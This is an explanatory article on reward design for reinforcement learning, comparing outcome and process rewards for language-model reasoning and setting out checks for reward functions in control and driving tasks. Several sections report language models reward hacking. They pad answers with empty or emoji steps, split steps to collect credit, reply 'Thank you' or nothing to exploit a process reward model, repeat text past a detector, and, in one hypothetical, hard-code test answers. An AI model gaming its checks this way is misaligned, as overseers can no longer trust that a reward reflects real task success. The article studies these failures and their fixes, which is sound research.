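A language model usually solves a problem by writing out its reasoning and then giving an answer. An outcome reward is a single score for the final answer, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward is a score for each step of the reasoning or, when the model acts as an agent, for each turn (one action and the reasoning behind it). Outcome rewards are sparse and process rewards are dense, so the choice between them resembles the one robot designers face. However, a pretrained model often succeeds without step-by-step rewards, and judging a step of reasoning is harder than measuring a robot's distance to its target.

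### How one score trains a whole answer

The model's actions are tokens, so an answer of 1,000 tokens is an episode of 1,000 steps with a reward on the last one. GRPO turns that reward into an advantage A and applies it to every token. Leaving aside its limits on the size of updates, the adjustment for one answer is proportional to

A × [∇log π(token 1) + ∇log π(token 2) + …]

where π is the probability that the model gave each token. The update pushes up every token in a correct answer, including those in useless or mistaken steps, and pushes down every token in a wrong one.

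Final-answer rewards distinguish useful steps from others only over many attempts. Suppose the model solves a problem in four of eight attempts, with an advantage of +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. If it checks its arithmetic in three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones, the advantages for checking add up to +2. For a remark that appears equally often in correct and wrong answers, they add up to zero.

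A model can learn from final-answer rewards only if some of its attempts succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that solved 15.6% of problems from the mathematics competition AIME at the start of reinforcement learning. During training, it made 16 attempts at each question. If each attempt had a 15.6% chance of success, at least one of the 16 would succeed 93% of the time. A program that picked tokens at random would almost never write a correct solution. Pretraining therefore makes early successes more likely, much as starting a robot near its goal does.

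The pretrained model has to be good enough, however. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME, but models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Size was not the only factor, as a later 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version.

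### Early comparisons of the two kinds of feedback

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. One version used reinforcement learning with a reward based only on the final answer. Another learned to imitate human step-by-step solutions, a form of process feedback that uses no reward. When the most common answer from 96 attempts was used, the first version was wrong on 23.5% of problems and the second on 22.3%.

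Their reasoning differed more. Human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained version's correct answers and 11.4% of the other version's. In one solution, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still calculated the right number of face masks. The percentages are rough estimates. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to find an error, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if only one had to.

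Uesato and colleagues also used learned reward models, which are trained to score answers. Reinforcement learning led to 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty reasoning with a reward model trained on outcomes, and 12.9% and 3.8% with one trained on steps. This more direct comparison found practically no difference. One reason may be that the outcome-trained reward model had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

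In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) got a clearer result with harder problems and far more data. They collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions and used them to train a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. When the model chose from 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, the chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model were trained on the same solutions.

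Lightman and colleagues only selected among finished solutions and did no reinforcement learning. Their results show that a process reward model can recognise good solutions from a model that was not trained to raise the reward model's scores, which is an easier test than recognising them from a model that was.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only outcomes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from rewards computed by simple rules. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known correct answer. For code, it ran the model's program on test cases. An equally weighted format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between specified tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers, recheck its work and try alternative methods, although it received no direct reward for doing so.

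DeepSeek gives three reasons for not using process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model trained on a learned judge's scores will eventually exploit the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the judge takes computing power and complicates the process.

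DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its own failure with these models does not show that they cannot work. In a later model, DeepSeek used learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, which no rule can check. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

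### How models exploit summed step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus a score between 0 and 1 for each step. Six steps that each score 0.9 add up to 5.4, more than the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", and then steps with just a single word or an emoji. One answer received a total of 146.

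Like the survival bonus for walking robots, the step scores added reward for each extra step, whether or not it helped. Lightman and colleagues had avoided this by multiplying the step probabilities. If each step has a probability of 0.98, a 10-step solution scores 0.82 and a 30-step solution scores 0.55, so padding lowers the score.

How Gao and colleagues labelled their training data probably contributed. For each step, another model completed the solution eight times, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. An empty step hardly changes the chance of success, so it usually gets the same label as the step before it. The test is also lenient, because a step from which only 10% of completions succeed still has a 57% chance of counting as correct. Human labels do not entirely solve the problem. In an early phase of labelling, Lightman and colleagues often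 got endless runs of reasonable steps that made very slow progress.

A model can also earn more reward by splitting its steps, without improving the solution. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) studies a reward for the part of a solution before the first error. With this reward, if a long fourth step contains an error, the model can break it into ten short steps with the error in the last, and the first nine then earn reward.

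In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the process reward model gave higher scores to introductory planning than to the steps that did the calculation. When training summed these scores, the language model learned to plan without solving the problem. Training collapsed by step 25, even in a version that also rewarded correct answers on some problems. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. More generally, *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, and that a policy can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better.

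### Limiting what extra steps can earn

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones lose reward. Delta subtracts the score of the next step:

reward = score of this step − score of the next step

The last step gets only the reward for the answer, and the step before it keeps its full score. If the earlier steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score, so padding later in the solution cannot raise an earlier step's return. The table gives accuracy on a set of competition problems.

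| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| With step scores added up | 11.2% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With both | 31.4% |

The figure for summed step scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because performance got much worse in later passes. The repairs prevented this, but the best version beat the simple final-answer reward by less than one percentage point. Using both repairs also improved five other models on almost every measure. A constant penalty per step was less reliable because it could still favour repetition over a correct solution.

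*Save the Good Prefix* uses a more targeted fix for splitting, withholding reward from a short stretch just before the first error, where the extra steps tend to appear. Models trained this way wrote far fewer steps and solved more problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes length penalties for individual steps, based on a separate estimate of the reward model's bias.

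### Rewarding progress

An empty step may be correct, but it makes no progress. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward the change in the chance of success:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance before it

Each step is rewarded by how much it changes a second model's chance of solving the problem. This second model, called the prover, completes the solution from the points before and after the step, which gives an estimate of its chance of success at each. A step that only restates the question leaves the prover's chance unchanged and gets no reward. When the reward was instead the chance of success itself, estimated with a strong prover, the model being trained learned only to rephrase the question.

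The formula resembles potential-based shaping with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Added up over an answer, the progress rewards come to the final outcome minus the chance at the start, so they would only make the outcome reward larger. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step with its own progress and not with the progress of later steps. The learning signal for a step is

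Q + α × progress

where Q is the model's own chance of success after the step and α is a weight. A good step in a failed answer can now earn credit. The cost is that the shaping theorem no longer protects the best policy, and the signal can favour the worse step if the prover and the model disagree strongly.

The prover also has to be of suitable strength. Little progress is measured if the prover is so weak that it fails from every starting point, or so strong that it always succeeds. Suppose a step raises a prover's chance of success from 20% to 30% on a single attempt, which is progress of 0.10. If the prover makes four attempts and keeps a correct one, progress rises to 0.17, but with 32 attempts it falls below 0.001. Using the model as its own prover would add nothing new, because its progress is the advantage that the outcome reward already provides.

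In reinforcement learning with models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and were about six times as sample-efficient. The smaller model was the better prover for training both models, even though they soon surpassed it. These results are much better evidence for process rewards than the small gains from Clip and Delta, although the models were far smaller than DeepSeek's.

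### Letting the worst step decide

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum. If a solution's steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.4 and 0.6, the sum is 1.7, and adding ten filler steps at 0.8 would raise it to 9.7. The minimum stays at −0.4. Every step up to and including the worst one receives −0.4, and later steps receive zero, so the model learns to avoid its worst error and whatever led to it.

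The experiments compared a reward for correct answers, a reward based on the minimum step score, and a mixture that used step scores on all the problems and answer checks on 10% of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Minimum step score | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
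| Mathematics, 7 billion | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Versions with step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the answer-only version. However, a single benchmark accounts for 4.5 points of the largest gain in the table, the mixture's five-point lead over answers alone for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

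Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run with step scores alone, the true success rate fell sharply at training step 270 while the step reward kept rising, because the model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without information about whether a solution would follow. The table does not show this fall because Cheng and colleagues reported the best saved version of each model. Checking answers on one problem in ten kept training stable for longer, which makes the mixture a practical compromise when known answers are scarce.

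### Getting step rewards without step labels

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge model by rewarding it only for correctly classifying whole solutions as successful or not. The judge reasons through the steps before giving its verdict, and this training also makes it better at finding faulty steps. This is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' finding that outcome-trained reward models learn to check steps. The result depends on the validity of the steps determining the outcome, which is not the case when faulty steps lead to the right answer.

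Demonstrations can provide rewards for individual tokens. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, trained a model on example answers and saved a copy halfway through. The reward for a token is

log(probability in the finished model) − log(probability in the halfway copy)

A token's reward is 0.69 if further training raised its probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and −0.69 if training halved its probability. In a wage calculation where someone had changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens did not change.

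The finished model's log probability is never positive, so using it alone as the reward would favour short answers. Subtracting the halfway copy's log probability counteracts this bias. Reinforcement learning with these rewards consistently improved four models' scores on instruction-following tests compared with imitation alone. The models given reinforcement learning also had extra training, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of scoring every token.

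### Rewards for each turn of an agent

An agent may take dozens of turns to repair a program or complete an online order, so a single final reward makes it hard to assign credit to each turn. Rewarding each turn should help, but good turns are harder to identify than good lines of algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and that designers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. For example, an agent that opens an irrelevant file may have wasted a turn or ruled out a possible cause of the bug.

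Turn-level rewards are most likely to work where a program can verify a subgoal. Bonuses of this kind helped the phone-app agent described earlier, although it was not a language model. For language models, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes automatically checking whether each part of a program returns the type of output it is supposed to produce. These checks need no step labels or learned judge, but they cover only the output's type. For example, they can confirm that a search returned a date, but not that the date is right.

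Two 2026 studies show how turn-level and final rewards can each fail over many turns. In the "dark room" experiments, the prediction reward did not help agents, even without the normalisation that made training collapse. This reward was given for prediction rather than progress, so the result is weak evidence against bonuses for verified subgoals.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues describe a failure they call template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning varies between attempts but hardly depends on the task. Such reasoning earns the same final reward as a real response to the task if both succeed. To detect the problem, they calculate which task in the batch was most likely to have produced a given piece of reasoning. With 64 tasks and fully collapsed reasoning, this method would identify the right task only 1.6% of the time. A related measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance.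 Entropy, which researchers commonly monitor instead, had a slightly negative correlation.

### When the outcome check is weak

Outcome rewards avoid the errors of a step judge, but a model can exploit them if passing the check is easier than doing the task. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, and the reward depends on three test lists. A program that recognises those lists and returns stored answers gets the same reward as one that can sort any list. If the model finds the shortcut first, training will reinforce it.

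Cheng and colleagues reported that a weak answer check ruined one of their mathematics training runs. They trained the general 7-billion-parameter model with the mixed reward, but doubled the step scores. The answer check gave 1 whenever the final answer matched the known one, regardless of the rest of the response. No highly repetitive responses passed until training step 361, when some long ones began to. Because the reward applies to every token, the update reinforced the repetition along with the correct answer. Rewards and accuracy collapsed at step 365.

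They then used a program that measured repeated text, and gave such responses no reward for the answer. This helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program did not detect. The process reward model did not detect the repetition either, since its training data contained no examples of it. The doubled step scores may have contributed to the problem, so the run is not a pure test of outcome rewards, but it shows how quickly a model can learn unwanted behaviour that the check does not detect.

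How much a designer can strengthen the check depends on the task. DeepSeek found that fixed rules and a language model that compares the response with a known answer were both robust against reward hacking. The language model works particularly well when the answer is a phrase or a sentence. Neither method extends easily to long-form writing, which may have no single correct answer.

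## How designers choose rewards and how to check them

Most designers choose rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train a learner on it, watch what it does and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards for driving had also used trial and error.

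Trial and error catches gross failures. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by tuning. But trial and error also selects whichever reward happened to work with one algorithm, one group of settings and one length of training. A designer who then compares several algorithms on that reward favours the one used to tune it.

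### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that is good for one learner is also good for another. Their task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

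They trained Q-learners on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the total task metric over 2,000 episodes. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, about 54% of reward pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

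Overfitting to the learner explains only part of this. Changing γ can change which policy is best under a reward, and the 5,196 rewards probably included some whose best policy was wrong anyway. The comparison of algorithms is cleaner because it used 107 rewards written by practitioners, all correct in at least the easier layouts of the grid. The correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, and ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 for the other pairings among these two, a deep Q-network and ordinary Q-learning. Chance must have lowered these correlations somewhat, since there were only ten runs per reward. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself.

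### What thirty practitioners wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 practitioners, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could for this task. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, yet 97% of them added shaping. On average, participants tried 4.1 different rewards.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy and scoring that policy on the task metric. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour. Only 47% did so in every layout, so 53% of participants had written a reward that ranked some worse behaviour above the intended one.

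The main cause was that participants tended to score each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on about one in eleven, an average of about 0.18. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often becomes thirsty before reaching it and loses 1 on nearly every step back to the water. By a rough calculation, fetching food then averages slightly less than zero per step, so the agent earns more by staying at the water and going hungry. If the food is three steps away, fetching it averages about 0.3, and the same reward works.

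Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant had tried a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with a deep Q-network, but submitted one with values as high as 100 that produced about 1,000. The 68% is a generous count because a difference of four steps per episode was enough, and the participant's own algorithm didn't have to be one of the three.

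Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that serves as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then tune the second by trial and error without changing what counts as success. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in one other case, when watching a trained agent changes the designer's view of what the task is.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests defining the task with a reward whose undiscounted return is easy to interpret. With −1 per step until the goal, the return is minus the time taken. With 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of winning. A reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step also favours the direct route, but its return is only minus the number of steps that the designer considers mistakes. This reward is wrong if the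 goal moves or the designer has misjudged the route.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to published driving rewards, ten of which they studied in detail. Four of the checks can show that a reward is wrong:

- It includes shaping that could change the best policy.
- It ranks two outcomes differently from the way people do.
- It makes too much risk worthwhile.
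- Trained policies have found a loophole in it.

The other four are warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, trial-and-error tuning and an incomplete description of the problem. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. None of the eight that used shaping separated it from the task reward.

Knox and colleagues compared the undiscounted return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. For example, the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway returns about 501 and staying parked returns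 0.

A learner with this reward still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the episode and forfeits the reward for the remaining 500 metres. However, the reward wrongly ranks a dangerous drive above not driving at all.

### The crash rate that a reward makes worthwhile

The other two rewards ranked staying parked above a certain crash, but they could still make a very risky drive worthwhile. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If G is the return of each outcome, then

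G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper on crossing junctions, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed a left turn of 20 metres that takes four seconds, a crash halfway through it, and a time limit of 20 seconds for the parked car:

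G(success) = 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

G(crash) = −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

G(parked) = −100 × 0.01 = −1

p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

Driving therefore has the higher expected return unless more than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. At that rate, the car crashes about once every 110 metres, after five and a half turns on average. Under the stricter of the two rewards, driving is worthwhile at up to about one crash per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

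These figures depend on assumed routes and speeds, but plausible changes to those assumptions would not close the gap. For instance, if the parked car lost nothing, the junction reward would make driving worthwhile at one crash every 260 metres instead of every 110. To hold the car to even the drunk teenagers' standard of about one crash in 2,000 kilometres, the designer would have to make driving worthwhile only at 100,000 or more successful turns per crash. With the original step penalty, that requires a crash penalty of about 180,000. A penalty that large could create the idling trap described earlier, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well or phasing the penalty in.

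Designers can choose such penalties more systematically by expressing every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued each prevented death at $11.6 million. Designers still have to describe the outcomes correctly. For example, if a taxi's reward is the share of the route completed, always stopping halfway has the same average return as completing half of all trips and cancelling the rest, although Knox and colleagues prefer the cancellations.

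### Measuring agreement with human rankings

Comparing a crash with a parked car gives a yes or a no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a graded measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. A person compares trajectories in pairs, and a program compares the same pairs by their returns. If the two agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, the coefficient is

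(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where X is the number of pairs tied only by return and Y the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so it can be fairly high even when the reward ranks a dangerous policy too high. Designers should therefore also look at which pairs the two rankings order differently. Here, lowering the return of a crash to below −90 would correct the order.

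Some earlier measures require a known correct reward for comparison, and others give only a pass or a fail. The coefficient requires only a person's ranking of trajectories. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant does not change it. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged if the compared trajectories start from the same states and never end. The result depends on which trajectories the person ranks, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set. In the Hungry Thirsty environment, scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200.

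In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. One complained that without help it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". The test favoured the coefficient because the rankings came from the task metric, which also determined which reward counted as better. A human expert's rankings would be less consistent.

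Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a harder test in which 11 practitioners chose all eight weights of a reward for a simulated moon landing. One of the researchers had judged pairs of video clips, and participants tried to match those judgements. All 11 saw the returns of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts when participants had not seen the coefficient and 63% when they had (p = 0.042).

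The groups were very small. The average and standard error for the five participants without the coefficient match what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. The coefficient also saved little labour, since participants adjusted the weights about 44 times with it and 50 without. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward models directly on a smooth version of the coefficient. In three simulated tasks, these models did at least as well as those trained with the standard method for learning from preferences.

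Researchers can also use the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a known one. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), five methods learned a reward for making a simulated humanoid stand, and the coefficients ranged from −0.01 to 0.63.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward code from a description of the task. Eureka (2024), the best-known early system, used GPT-4 to write hundreds of candidate rewards for simulated control tasks and improved them through evolutionary search. Text2Reward (2024) generated dense rewards from a task description and a compact summary of the environment. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues call the results impressive but note that these systems revealed little about why generated rewards fail.

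Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in rewards written in a single attempt. One was a small reward on every step that added up to more than the reward for finishing, as with the agent that walked in circles. The other was a misunderstanding of the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action. To repair a reward, their program used the short trials and warnings described earlier. Each trial lasted 500 episodes, and the language model could revise the reward up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, with agents trained by PPO on rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5.

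| Task | No shaping | Single attempt | After repair | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key and corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Cross a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

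Generated rewards helped most where the task had clear subgoals, such as picking up a key. In the lava and four-room tasks, agents did better without shaping. Longer training does not explain the gains on the first two tasks, because agents without shaping reached only 4.7% and 12.9% when trained for as many episodes as the whole repair process used.

The repair process accounts for only part of the success. When the model received the results without guidance about faults, success fell to 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% on the corridor task. With a fixed list of common faults but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% and 70.7%, not significantly different from the full process. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a complete description of the environment before their first attempt. Across six comparisons, repair changed success by between −5.6 and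 +15.7 percentage points, and none of the changes were significant after correction for multiple tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% on the key-and-door task at its first attempt.

Generating several rewards and keeping the best also worked well. On the key-and-door task, the standard deviation of success was 47.5 points across generated rewards, but only 0.3 points across training runs with the same reward. Choosing the best of three raised success from 58.3% to 92.3%. These results support starting with a full description and a list of common faults, then testing several candidates on the task metric.

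Automatic warnings can make a good reward worse if they rely on the wrong measure of success. The simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside high returns and warned of reward hacking every time. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. On the hopping task, the average return was 525 with the revised rewards and 882 with the standard reward, for the same total training. Basing the warnings on trends in the return instead stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

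### Four checks, in order

Together, these studies support four checks, though none of them tests a complete checklist. The second and third checks need only arithmetic, so a designer can do them before training.

1. **Score every trained policy on the task metric.** Write the metric down before tuning the reward. If other people will use the reward, test it with a second algorithm too.
2. **Compare the returns of good and bad trajectories.** Their order should match a person's ranking. Include a gamble, such as nine safe drives and one crash, because a reward can rank certain outcomes correctly and still make too much risk worthwhile.
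3. **Calculate the value of idling, looping and quitting.** Use the discount factor and time limit from training. The intended behaviour should have a higher return than doing nothing, repeating the most rewarding loop or ending the episode at once, in the hardest layout as well as the easiest.
4. **Repeat the calculations after any rescaling.** A designer can skip this step after multiplying every reward by the same positive constant.
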